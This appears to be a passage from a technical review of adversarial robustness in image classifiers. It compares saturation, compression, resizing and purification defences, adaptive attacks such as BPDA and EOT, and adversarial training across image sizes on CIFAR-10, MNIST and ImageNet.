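They trained wide residual networks on each version, with and without adversarial training, and attacked the adversarially trained ones using PGD at 8/255. The last column shows the share of predictions, right or wrong, that the attack could not change.

| Level | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust accuracy | Predictions unchanged |
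|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 99.1% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |

Robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.4% at level 16, while the same network's clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 79.9%. (The paper's main text gives 79.7% and 80.0% for level 16, but its detailed results list those figures for levels 256 and ∞.) With ordinary training, clean accuracy fell by only about 2 points over the same range.

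Thresholding explains why robust accuracy levels off near 80%. The CIFAR-10 pixel values closest to 0.5 are 127/255 and 128/255. Level 8 moves these to about 0.375 and 0.625, and level 16 to 0.25 and 0.75. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can't push any pixel across 0.5 at either level. A classifier could therefore round each pixel to 0 or 1 and apply the ordinary network for fully binarized images, which would keep its 80.3% accuracy under any such attack. The adversarially trained networks came close to this accuracy but did not exceed it.

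Ordinary networks score higher at level 16 because they also use finer differences in shade, which an attacker can easily disturb. Level 16 changes pixel values of 0.8 and 0.9 to about 0.97 and 0.99, close enough that a change of 8/255 can make them identical. Saturation thus makes the difference between the dark and light halves of the range harder to attack, and the differences within each half easier.

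Robust accuracy depends heavily on whether images are rounded before or after the attack. When Chen and colleagues rounded CIFAR-10 to two levels and retrained without adversarial training, clean accuracy was 80.38%, almost the same as Ding and colleagues' 80.3% on binarized images. With adversarial retraining, Chen and colleagues' robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 38.32%, against 79.7% for Ding and colleagues. In Chen and colleagues' setup, the attacker changes the photograph before it is rounded and can flip pixels close to the threshold, whereas in Ding and colleagues' the attacker changes an image that is already binary. Saturating photographs is therefore not a defence for someone who receives them after the attack.

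### Making MNIST greyer

For MNIST, Ding and colleagues did the opposite. They averaged a small square of pixels around each pixel and replaced the pixel's value with that average if the average was larger. With a window of three, the single row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0.33, 1, 1, 0.33, 0), so the stroke stays white but gains a grey border. They also made a binarized version by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1.

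| MNIST version | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarized | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Smoothed, 3×3 window | 99.2% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| Smoothed, 5×5 window | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| Smoothed, 8×8 window | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

Smoothing barely affected ordinary training but lowered robust accuracy by up to 12 points. This fits the threshold rule, because a change of 0.3 can move some grey border values across 0.5. Even the most heavily smoothed digits remained far more robust than CIFAR-10 photographs, although the attack budget on the digits was almost ten times as large, so binary pixels account for only part of MNIST's advantage.

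Ding and colleagues found a much larger difference with a certified defence. Provable robust error is the share of test images for which the method cannot guarantee a correct label under attack. A small network trained at a budget of 0.3 had a provable robust error of 3.00% on binarized MNIST, with 97.65% clean accuracy. The same method gave an error of 37.70% on the original digits.

Most of this gap came from the method. *CTBENCH* (2024), a comparison of newer ways to train certified networks, reports 93.95% certified accuracy on the original digits at the same budget, so the error is now about 6%. That result used a larger network as well as better training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds that three of these methods reach very similar results when tuned well, and concludes that they have probably hit a performance barrier on MNIST at 0.3.

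Some of the remaining errors may come from the digits themselves. *CTBENCH* compared six certified networks on the 10,000 test images and found 452 images that none of them could certify. If the networks failed independently, the expected number would be close to zero. But all six rely on similar approximations, so these images might be difficult only for this family of methods.

### Brightness and edges

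Ding and colleagues also tested gamma correction, a common way to adjust a photograph's exposure by replacing each pixel value x with x^γ. A γ of 0.6 brightens a mid-grey of 0.5 to 0.66, and a γ of 1.4 darkens it to 0.38. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with five values of γ from 0.6 to 1.4. After ordinary training, clean accuracy stayed almost constant across these values, but after adversarial training both clean and robust accuracy varied widely.

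Gamma correction changes contrast by an amount that depends on pixel brightness. Near a pixel value x, it multiplies small differences by γ·x^(γ−1). With γ = 1.4, this factor is 0.56 at x = 0.1, so a fixed perturbation budget becomes almost twice as large relative to differences between dark shades. With γ = 0.6, differences between dark shades grow, but those between bright shades shrink. The effect on robustness should therefore depend on whether the useful detail is in the dark or bright shades. Ding and colleagues warn that two datasets of the same objects, photographed under different lighting, could give different robustness scores for the same training method.

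Their next test used Fashion-MNIST and a version in which an edge detector replaced each garment with white outlines on black.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST edges | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines contain less information than the photographs, and ordinary networks classify them less accurately, but they are much easier to defend, with robust accuracy 21 points higher. Both versions have the same image size, number of classes and number of training images, so a harder classification task is not necessarily harder to make robust. As with saturation, the attacker changes the finished outlines, not the photographs that the edge detector processed.

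### Explanations that Ding and colleagues tested

Ding and colleagues considered whether binary images simply leave the attacker less room to change pixels. A mid-grey pixel can move up or down by ε, but a black pixel can only become lighter. For a completely binary image with d pixel values, the set of allowed changes therefore has a volume of ε^d instead of (2ε)^d. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, full saturation reduces the average log volume by 2,988 bits.

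To test this, they let PGD push pixel values below 0 and above 1, which restores the full volume.

| Dataset version | Robust accuracy, values kept between 0 and 1 | Robust accuracy, no limits on values |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarized | 98.1% | 96.1% |
| MNIST, original | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed, 5×5 window | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 43.2% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
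| CIFAR-10, level ∞ | 79.7% | 79.4% |

Letting pixel values go beyond black and white hardly helped the attacker, so Ding and colleagues rejected this explanation. This may be because lowering a black pixel from 0 to −0.3 widens the range of possible perturbations but brings the pixel no closer to white, so thresholding would still turn it black.

They also measured the distance between classes. For each image, they averaged the L2 distances to the nearest 10% of images from other classes. They then averaged the smallest 10% of these results within each class, and averaged those over the classes. This distance rose steadily with saturation, and robust accuracy mostly rose with it. However, the original MNIST was slightly more robust than the most lightly smoothed version, even though the original's classes were closer together.

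For a more direct test, they reduced the contrast of original and binarized digits until the distance between classes was the same as for smoothed digits. If this distance determined robustness, the three versions in each row of the next table would have the same robust accuracy.

| Distance between classes | Smoothed | Original, reduced contrast | Binarized, reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
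| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

The binarized digits stayed 7 to 9 points ahead of the smoothed ones. In the first row, their contrast is 0.821 times the original, so black becomes 0.09 and white 0.91. A change of 0.3 still can't move either value across 0.5, nor could it at any contrast above 0.6 times the original. The L2 distance adds up differences over the whole image and doesn't measure whether individual pixels can cross a threshold.

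Ding and colleagues chose L2 because they thought L∞ distances between images were always close to 1. Yang and colleagues later reported that the smallest L∞ distances between classes were 3 to 7 times typical perturbation budgets. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the smallest distance is therefore at most 0.22, far below 1, so an L∞ version of the test could still be informative for photographs.

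Larger networks and more data did not remove the differences either. Robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 was 35.0% for the narrowest network and 43.2% for the widest, compared with 69.2% and 79.7% on the fully saturated version. The widest network had 90.3% accuracy under attack on the original training images, so its main problem was generalising that robustness to new images. More training images improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 throughout the tested range, while on MNIST the gains stopped at about 27,000 images.

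### What thresholding does not explain

Thresholding explains results well for images with a wide gap between dark and light pixels, but less well for ordinary photographs. At a budget of 8/255, few pixels in a photograph lie close enough to 0.5 to cross it (about 6% if the values were evenly spread). Those few are still enough to make a rounded image unreliable, and no simple rule predicts how many crossings a network can tolerate. Ding and colleagues found that binarized MNIST and fully saturated CIFAR-10 respond differently to more training data, although both contain only 0s and 1s in each channel, so the subject of the pictures must matter as well.

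Better training has since narrowed the gap between original and saturated photographs. The leading RobustBench network has 73.71% robust accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images against perturbations of the size Ding and colleagues allowed. That is 6 points below their result for fully saturated images, whereas the gap in their experiment was 36.5 points. Newer training might also raise robust accuracy on moderately saturated images, which retain more detail.

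The density of each class could also help explain the results. The survey *It Is All About Data* reports that attacks tend to succeed where a class's examples are sparse, and stresses that density and the distance between classes are closely related. Binarizing digits removes small differences in shade, so it could affect both. Ding and colleagues matched only the distance between classes, so their scaled datasets could still differ in density.

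*Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) tested halftoning, a printing technique that represents greys with patterns of black and white dots, as a way to make photographs binary without losing their shading. Error diffusion creates these patterns by rounding each pixel to black or white and passing the rounding error on to its neighbours. Combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it improved robustness against all four attacks in the study and gave better clean accuracy than adversarial training alone. But the defence halftones the image after the attack, so an attacker can still alter the dot pattern, and a small change to one pixel can affect how its neighbours round. A convincing test therefore needs an adaptive attack.

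## Defences that compress or resize the image

Some defences leave the network unchanged and process each image x before classifying it. If f is the network and g the processing step, the defended classifier is f(g(x)). The processing is meant to erase the attacker's change while keeping what the network needs to recognise the object. Image size could matter because a large photograph can lose more detail than a small one before it becomes unrecognisable.

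### JPEG compression

JPEG divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and represents each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for most of the finer patterns. At quality 75 out of 100, the usual step sizes for brightness range from 5 to 61 on the 0-to-255 scale.

If an attacker moves every pixel in a block up or down by 1/255 at random, the strength of each pattern changes by about 1, which is less than half the smallest rounding step. Any strength that started at a rounded value therefore rounds back to it, and the perturbation disappears. If the attacker moves every pixel by 10/255 instead, the strengths change by about 10. This is more than half a step for about a third of the patterns, mostly coarse ones, so part of the perturbation survives.

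Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy found this dependence on budget in one of the first tests of the defence, *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016). They reasoned that most image datasets consist of JPEG files, that a perturbation almost certainly moves an image away from the set of possible JPEG files, and that compressing the image again might bring it back. They used FGSM to attack OverFeat, an early ImageNet network with 221×221 inputs, then compressed the attacked images at JPEG quality 75.

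| FGSM budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Accuracy on unaltered images was 58%, so compression recovered most of the loss at the smallest budget and little of it at the largest. As a control, the researchers shuffled the pixel changes that JPEG made to each attacked image and added them to that image instead of compressing it. Accuracy fell to 7%, so noise of the same strength does not explain the recovery.

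*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the benefit of compression mainly to the loss of high-frequency content, the finest patterns in an image. JPEG2000, a later format, worked better than JPEG in those tests, especially at high compression.

### Total variance minimisation and random resizing

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, proposed total variance minimisation (TVM) as a defence. It drops a random selection of pixel values and rebuilds the image from the rest by solving

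min over z of ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z).

Here x is the attacked image and z the rebuilt one. M is 1 for each value kept and 0 for each value dropped, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns. The first term keeps z close to the kept values of x, and the second makes z smooth. Guo and colleagues dropped half of the values and set λ to 0.03.

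In a single row of pixels, (0.53, 0.47, 0.53, 0.47) has a total variation of 0.18, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has none. Minimising the total variation therefore flattens small fluctuations like those an attacker adds to a plain background, but it also flattens real texture.

Guo and colleagues tested three other simple transformations (JPEG compression, cropping and rounding pixel values to fewer levels) and a more elaborate one, quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs. For cropping, they took 30 random 90×90-pixel crops from each 224×224 photograph, enlarged them to full size and averaged the network's predictions.

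In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each 299×299 photograph to a random size of up to 330×330 and placed it at a random position in a black 331×331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and moves the perturbation relative to the network's filters, so a pattern tuned to one alignment may no longer work. The defence required no retraining and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

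### Why small images have less to spare

These defences all rely on redundant information in the image. In a 224×224 photograph, a dropped pixel usually has neighbours of nearly the same colour, and JPEG can discard the finest patterns because coarser ones still show the object. But a stroke in a 14×14 digit may be only one or two pixels wide, so discarding fine patterns can erase parts of the digit.

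TVM has a similar problem with thin lines. Fading a white stroke on a black background reduces the total variation by about the same amount whether the stroke is one pixel wide or four, but fading the thin stroke changes only a quarter as many pixels. The same λ therefore damages thin strokes more. Dropping half of the pixel values also leaves only about 98 in a 14×14 digit. A crop covering the same proportion of the image as Guo and colleagues' crops would keep even fewer, at about 6×6 pixels.

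### Compressed images at different sizes

Pan and Zufelt applied TVM and JPEG to the datasets from their resizing experiment, with the same attacks and budgets. They chose these defences because neither depends on a particular network or attack. The table leaves out DeepFool, which gave a different pattern.

| Dataset and defence | Smaller budgets | Largest budgets |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TVM | Larger images usually better | 14×14 far better than 56×56 against BIM and PGD at 16/255 |
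| MNIST, JPEG | Larger images usually better | No reversal reported |
| Fashion-MNIST, both defences | Larger images usually better | 14×14 far better than 56×56 at 16/255 |
| CIFAR-100, TVM | 32×32 best in almost every case | 32×32 still best |
| CIFAR-100, JPEG | Larger images better | Larger images lose accuracy faster, and 16×16 is best against BIM at 16/255 |
| ImageNet, TVM | 224×224 best | 224×224 still best, despite the steepest fall |
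| ImageNet, JPEG | Larger images better | 224×224 very poor at 8/255 and 16/255 |

Without a defence, the smallest digits were the most robust, but compression reversed the order at small attack budgets. On 14×14 MNIST images, TVM lowered the network's accuracy on attacked digits at every budget up to 8/255.

On CIFAR-100 with TVM, the 32×32 images scored 14% higher than the 16×16 images and 2% to 5% higher than the 64×64 images at small budgets. At large budgets, they scored about 5% higher than both.

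Pan and Zufelt explain the results as a balance between two effects. Compression destroys useful features in small images while leaving enough of them in large ones. But an attacker can perturb a large image in more ways, which matters more as the budget grows.

The rounding in JPEG may explain the reversal. At a small budget, compression removes most of the perturbation, so a network's sensitivity to it matters little. At a large budget, some of the perturbation survives, and by the √d rule the same change per pixel affects a network more when images are larger. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't explain why 224×224 photographs keep their lead with TVM.

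The harm to small digits may also be partly avoidable. Pan and Zufelt do not describe training any network on compressed images, so their networks were probably not trained on TVM's distortions. Guo and colleagues found that training on transformed images made all their defences much more effective. A network trained on 14×14 digits processed with TVM might therefore lose less accuracy, although it could not recover strokes that TVM had erased.

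### Whether the attacks allowed for the defence

Pan and Zufelt describe their attacks as white-box. For a defended classifier, that should include access to the compression step, but their description covers only the network. They name no adaptive attack and no method for computing gradients through JPEG or TVM. Standard gradient attacks need such a method because JPEG rounds numbers and TVM solves a random optimisation problem for every image.

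They also write that the defences return accuracy to nearly its original level, which fits a simpler procedure of attacking the undefended network and then compressing the attacked image. Their defended results are therefore best read as measuring how well a perturbation survives processing that the attacker did not expect.

### Why DeepFool looked easy to stop

Pan and Zufelt conclude that compression easily defeats DeepFool on all five datasets. Accuracy after either defence was almost the same at every perturbation budget from 2/255 to 16/255. It stayed above 97% on 56×56 MNIST digits even at 16/255. They suggest that DeepFool's perturbations are easier to remove because they point towards the decision boundary instead of in the direction that most increases the loss.

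A simpler explanation is that DeepFool stops too early. *Deep Bayesian Image Set Classification* (Mirnateghi, Shah and Bennamoun, 2021) describes it as repeating small steps until the label changes, which produces a smaller perturbation than FGSM does. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label whenever a score is above 0, and an image starts with a score of 3. DeepFool might move the score to −0.06, a change of 3.06. If the score is linear and compression removes 5% of the perturbation, the score rises to about 0.09 and the label is correct again. An attack that uses the full perturbation it is allowed might push the score to −6, and compression would then have to remove more than two thirds of the perturbation to restore the correct label.

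Stopping early also explains why the budget made no difference. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so raising the limit from 2/255 to 16/255 allows larger changes but does not make DeepFool produce them. The four budgets in Pan and Zufelt's graphs probably produced nearly the same perturbations.

Xie and colleagues' results support this account. DeepFool reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3, a convolutional network for 299×299 images, to 2.6% on pictures of 330×330 pixels. Resizing the attacked pictures by one pixel, to 331×331, restored accuracy to 99.4%. Even a random change in brightness restored accuracy to 79.4% after DeepFool, compared with 34.5% after the Carlini–Wagner attack.

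Guo and colleagues tested this more directly by enlarging the DeepFool perturbations to match those of the other attacks. They measured size as the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the L2 norm of the image, and set it to 0.06 on average. For a photograph whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, this is a typical change of about 8/255 per value. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks trained on transformed images. The attacker had the network's parameters but did not know about the transformation. I-FGSM applies FGSM repeatedly.

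| Attack | Cropping | TVM | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.41% | 66.29% | 69.66% |
| FGSM | 49.52% | 31.37% | 39.55% |
| I-FGSM | 43.89% | 40.99% | 33.22% |
| DeepFool | 44.92% | 44.69% | 34.54% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.06% | 48.41% | 30.51% |

When perturbations were the same size, DeepFool was neither the easiest nor the hardest attack to stop with any of the three defences. The direction of its perturbation therefore gives the defender no particular advantage, and an attacker who expects compression can make the perturbation larger.

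### Attacks designed for these defences

The main objection to compression and resizing is that they fail against an attacker who plans for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, including those of Guo and colleagues and Xie and colleagues. Seven worked mainly by making gradients missing, wrong or random. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

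For steps such as JPEG that have no useful gradient, the attack relies on the fact that the processed image g(x) looks much like x. It runs the defence normally to get g(x), computes the network's gradient there and applies that gradient to x as if the processing step had changed nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many repetitions. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

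For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random transformations t, using the identity

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))],

where E means the average. This method, expectation over transformation (EOT), finds one perturbation that works for most of the sizes, positions or dropped pixels that the defence might choose. TVM is random and also lacks a useful gradient, so the attack on it combines the two methods.

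| Defence | Images | Budget | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' strongest transformation | ImageNet | 0.005, root mean square | Over 60% | 0% |
| Xie and colleagues' random resizing | ImageNet | L∞, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0.0% |

(For the first defence, the paper's text gives a root mean square of 0.05, but its summary of results gives 0.005. The smaller figure fits the stated relative size of 0.01.)

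A root mean square of 0.005 is about 1.3/255 per pixel value, so Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with perturbations about a sixth as large as those in the preceding comparison of DeepFool with other attacks. They also made the network give a randomly chosen wrong label on every image, which is harder than causing just any error.

Xie and colleagues had considered attackers who knew about the resizing. Their strongest attack had to succeed on 21 fixed combinations of size and position at once, and they tested it on 500 images. These are the results for Inception-v3:

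| Attack | No defence | Resizing, attacker unaware | Resizing, attack on 21 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

The defence's designers thought it computationally impossible to attack all 12,528 combinations of size and position. EOT doesn't need to attack them all, because a fresh random sample at each step is enough to estimate the average gradient. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the earlier attack was too specialised to its 21 fixed combinations. With EOT, the network mislabelled every image ten times out of ten, even though the defence drew a new size and position each time.

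In the earlier figures, FGSM, which takes a single step, did more damage than two attacks that take many. Athalye and colleagues list this as a sign that the attacker is relying on misleading gradients, although here FGSM also used a larger perturbation. Another sign they list is an attack that doesn't become more successful as its budget grows, which Pan and Zufelt saw with DeepFool.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers had begun to treat checking for the five signs of obscured gradients as a sufficient test. They argue that some defences that use randomness can pass it and still owe most of their apparent robustness to obscured gradients.

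### What adaptive attacks mean for the results on size

Pan and Zufelt's finding that larger images benefit more from compression therefore applies only when the attacker doesn't know about the compression. Both of the defeated ImageNet defences used large inputs (299×299 for Xie and colleagues' network), so redundant pixels did not protect them. With TVM, accuracy remained highest on Pan and Zufelt's 224×224 photographs at every budget, but an adaptive attack might reduce accuracy to zero at every size, or change how the sizes rank. Settling this would require running BPDA and EOT separately at each size, with enough steps for the attack to converge.

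The less demanding setting is still somewhat relevant in practice, because a real attacker may not know how a service processes its images. Guo and colleagues combined cropping, TVM and quilting with a different network from the one the attacker used. This classifier scored 75.1% on clean photographs and between 70% and 72% on attacked ones. But an attacker who learned or guessed the processing could do much better, and Pan and Zufelt's stated aim was to test white-box attacks.

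Unlike random resizing, shrinking an image by averaging blocks of pixels offers a guarantee that holds even against an attacker who knows about the averaging. But the guarantee depends on the robustness of the network that receives the small image, so it is weak if that network has no defence of its own.

### Purifying images with a generative model

Compression removes fine detail regardless of what the picture shows. Purification instead uses a generative model, a network that has learned what typical images look like, to replace the input with a similar but more typical image. Purification relies on the idea that perturbations move images away from the data manifold, the set of points where typical images lie.

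PixelDefend searches within a small distance of the input for an image with a higher probability under its generative model. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031 with an otherwise undefended network. They had ruled out attacking the whole system because gradients vanish over so many steps of computation. Athalye and colleagues avoided those gradients by using BPDA, and accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

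Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image that its generator can produce. On MNIST it kept 55% accuracy under BPDA, at a root mean square change of 0.005. The much higher accuracy than the 9% on CIFAR-10 is poor evidence that digits are easier to purify, because the two tests used different norms and different generative models. Athalye and colleagues also found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. In practice, the search for the closest image is imperfect and sometimes changes these examples, so some of the remaining accuracy comes from search errors.

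### Defences that do not carry over to ImageNet

A defence that works on small images may also not work on large ones. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues note that JumpReLU, which changes the network's ReLUs so that they ignore weak positive signals, works well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. ImageNet has larger images, but it also has more classes and more varied pictures, so image size may not be the cause.

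The choice of test images can matter as much as the choice of dataset. Pestana and colleagues divided ImageNet images into a robust group, which is hard to perturb, and a non-robust group. They tested a defence that applies a random series of transformations from a pool of 25 that includes JPEG compression and blurring. Against a PGD attack with a budget of 0.02 on a ResNet, the defence raised accuracy from 0% to 4.1% on the non-robust images and from 43.9% to 57.2% on the robust ones.

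Random resizing may have looked effective in its original tests partly because the test images were easy. Xie and colleagues used only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly, and Pestana and colleagues treat such agreement as a sign that an image is easy. The choice of images is less likely to have affected Pan and Zufelt's comparison of sizes within each dataset, because they resized the same pictures instead of choosing new ones for each size.

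## Adversarial training on small and large images

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the input. It has generally held up better against adaptive attacks than compression and random resizing have, because it doesn't work by obscuring gradients. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, which rises steeply with image size.

### The procedure and its cost

For each batch of training images, adversarial training first runs K steps of PGD against the current network (the inner attack) and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attack on the next batch uses the updated network.

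Every attack step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the pixels. The weight update needs one more of each. An image therefore costs about K + 1 double passes per epoch (one round through the training data), compared with one in ordinary training. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so the work in each pass is roughly proportional to the number of pixels. Altogether,

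training cost ∝ images × epochs × (K + 1) × height × width.

The table applies this formula, with ordinary training on 224×224 images as 1.

| Image width in pixels | Ordinary training | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 112 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 224 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 380 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 32 |

Measured training times vary less than the formula predicts. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) report in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that training with K = 1 takes only about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, probably in part because the attack needs no gradients for the weights. *Efficient Conditional Pre-training for Transfer Learning* (2020) found that halving the image width to 112 pixels almost halved the time for ordinary training, although the formula predicts a fall to a quarter. Loading images and other overheads may account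 for the difference.

ImageNet is also a much larger dataset than CIFAR-10. For the same network, one epoch of ImageNet with K = 1 takes about 230 times as much computation as one epoch of CIFAR-10 with K = 10. Researchers therefore usually train ImageNet networks with only one to three attack steps.

The weaker training attack costs some robustness. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, measured this on a small ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design ideas borrowed from transformers. After 50 epochs, it had 46.4% robust accuracy with K = 1 and 47.5% with K = 2. Training for 300 epochs with K = 3 raised this to 50.2%, at 12 times the cost of the cheapest version. (These figures and those below are for ImageNet and an L∞ budget of 4/255, unless stated otherwise.)

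### What more pixels offer the defender

A larger photograph contains more detail, which helps the network recognise the object. It is also more redundant, so a network can average neighbouring pixels to cancel part of the attacker's change. But with the same L∞ budget, the attacker can upscale any change that works on the small image and can also use finer patterns that the small image cannot hold. Adversarial training shows the network only one change per image in each epoch, so a larger image leaves more directions of change untested.

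Xie, Tan and colleagues tested which effect is stronger. They trained ResNet-50 at three image sizes with K = 1 and tested each network at the size it was trained on, using 200 steps of PGD. Most of their networks used SILU, the smooth function x/(1 + e^(−x)), instead of ReLU.

| Image width | Cost of each pass | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 1 | 69.7% | 42.3% |
| 299 | 1.8 | 70.9% | 43.8% |
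| 380 | 2.9 | 71.6% | 44.1% |

Both accuracies rose with image size, although it was commonly believed at the time that larger images would be harder to defend. With ordinary ReLUs, robust accuracy rose from 33.0% at 224 pixels to 36.9% at 380 pixels. Full-size photographs had also done better in the experiment with 12 broad ImageNet classes, but at a much smaller budget.

Xie, Tan and colleagues suggest two reasons why larger images may help adversarial training. Larger images may allow stronger attacks during training, which would make the network more robust. They also increase the network's capacity, because the network applies the same filters at more positions. Training on 224-pixel photographs enlarged to 380 pixels would help separate the benefit of extra computation from that of extra detail.

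The gains are small enough that the strength of the attack used to measure them matters. On the 224-pixel network, increasing the number of PGD steps from 50 to 200 lowered robust accuracy from 42.7% to 42.3%, which the researchers took as a sign that the attack had converged. If the attack converged more slowly on 380-pixel images, part of the 1.8-point gain would come from a weaker attack.

### An experiment with the opposite result

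Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also used adversarial training, but their networks for larger photographs failed after smaller changes per pixel. The results disagree partly because they counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. This leaves out the gain in clean accuracy, which robust accuracy includes.

The training attack used by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues may be a more important reason. It was an L2 attack of up to 200 steps with a step size of 0.01, and it stopped as soon as the label changed. If each step had an L2 length of 0.01, the usual meaning of step size in such attacks, the total change could not exceed 2 at any image size. Spread evenly, that is 4.6/255 per pixel value at 64 pixels, but 0.7/255 at 400 pixels. Xie, Tan and colleagues allowed a change of 4/255 per pixel value at every image size.

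The networks for large images therefore trained against much smaller changes per pixel. This could explain some of their lower robustness per pixel, but it can't explain the similar decline in undefended networks. Repeating the experiment with a training budget fixed per pixel would show how much of the decline remains.

### Changing only the size of the test images

Singh and colleagues trained their networks on 224×224 images and tested them on the same photographs at other sizes, without retraining. The table gives their large ConvNeXt's results under AutoAttack. This network's first layers form a "convolutional stem", which shrinks the image gradually instead of cutting it into patches at once.

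| L∞ budget | 192 px | 224 px | 256 px | 288 px | 320 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

Slightly larger test images helped at every budget. At 4/255, the network kept 74% of its clean accuracy at 224 pixels and between 73% and 75% at the larger sizes, so nearly all of the benefit came from better recognition of unaltered photographs. At 8/255, it kept 40% at 224 pixels and only 36% at 320, and the larger images did worse overall. The best image size depends on the budget because, as the attack gets stronger, extra detail helps less and the attacker's extra freedom matters more.

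Seven other networks, including vision transformers, also did best at 256 or 288 pixels, with gains in robust accuracy of 0.2 to 2.2 points. Each test used 5,000 images, so a one-point difference in a single network could be partly due to chance. But all seven improved, so a small real gain is likely.

These gains may come from the apparent size of objects rather than from extra detail. Training on enlarged random crops tends to make objects look bigger than they do in test images, and using larger test images brings them closer to the size the network saw in training. Stronger attacks during training cannot explain the gains, because the training did not change.

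### Why L∞ and L2 can disagree

A fixed L∞ budget allows the same change per pixel at any image size, but a fixed L2 budget of ε, spread evenly over an image's d pixel values, allows a change of only ε/√d in each. The same L2 budget therefore allows only a weaker attack on a larger image.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists results for a still larger ConvNeXt from Singh and colleagues, tested at two image sizes with a fixed attack budget in each of three norms. The network had been trained only against L∞ attacks. The last two columns are calculated from the budgets and give the change to each pixel value when the attacker spreads the change evenly across the image.

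| Norm and budget | Accuracy, 224 px | Accuracy, 320 px | Even change, 224 px | Even change, 320 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 4/255 | 57.7% | 59.4% | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| L2, 2 | 47.0% | 56.2% | 1.3/255 | 0.9/255 |
| L1, 75 | 22.2% | 33.8% | 0.13/255 | 0.06/255 |

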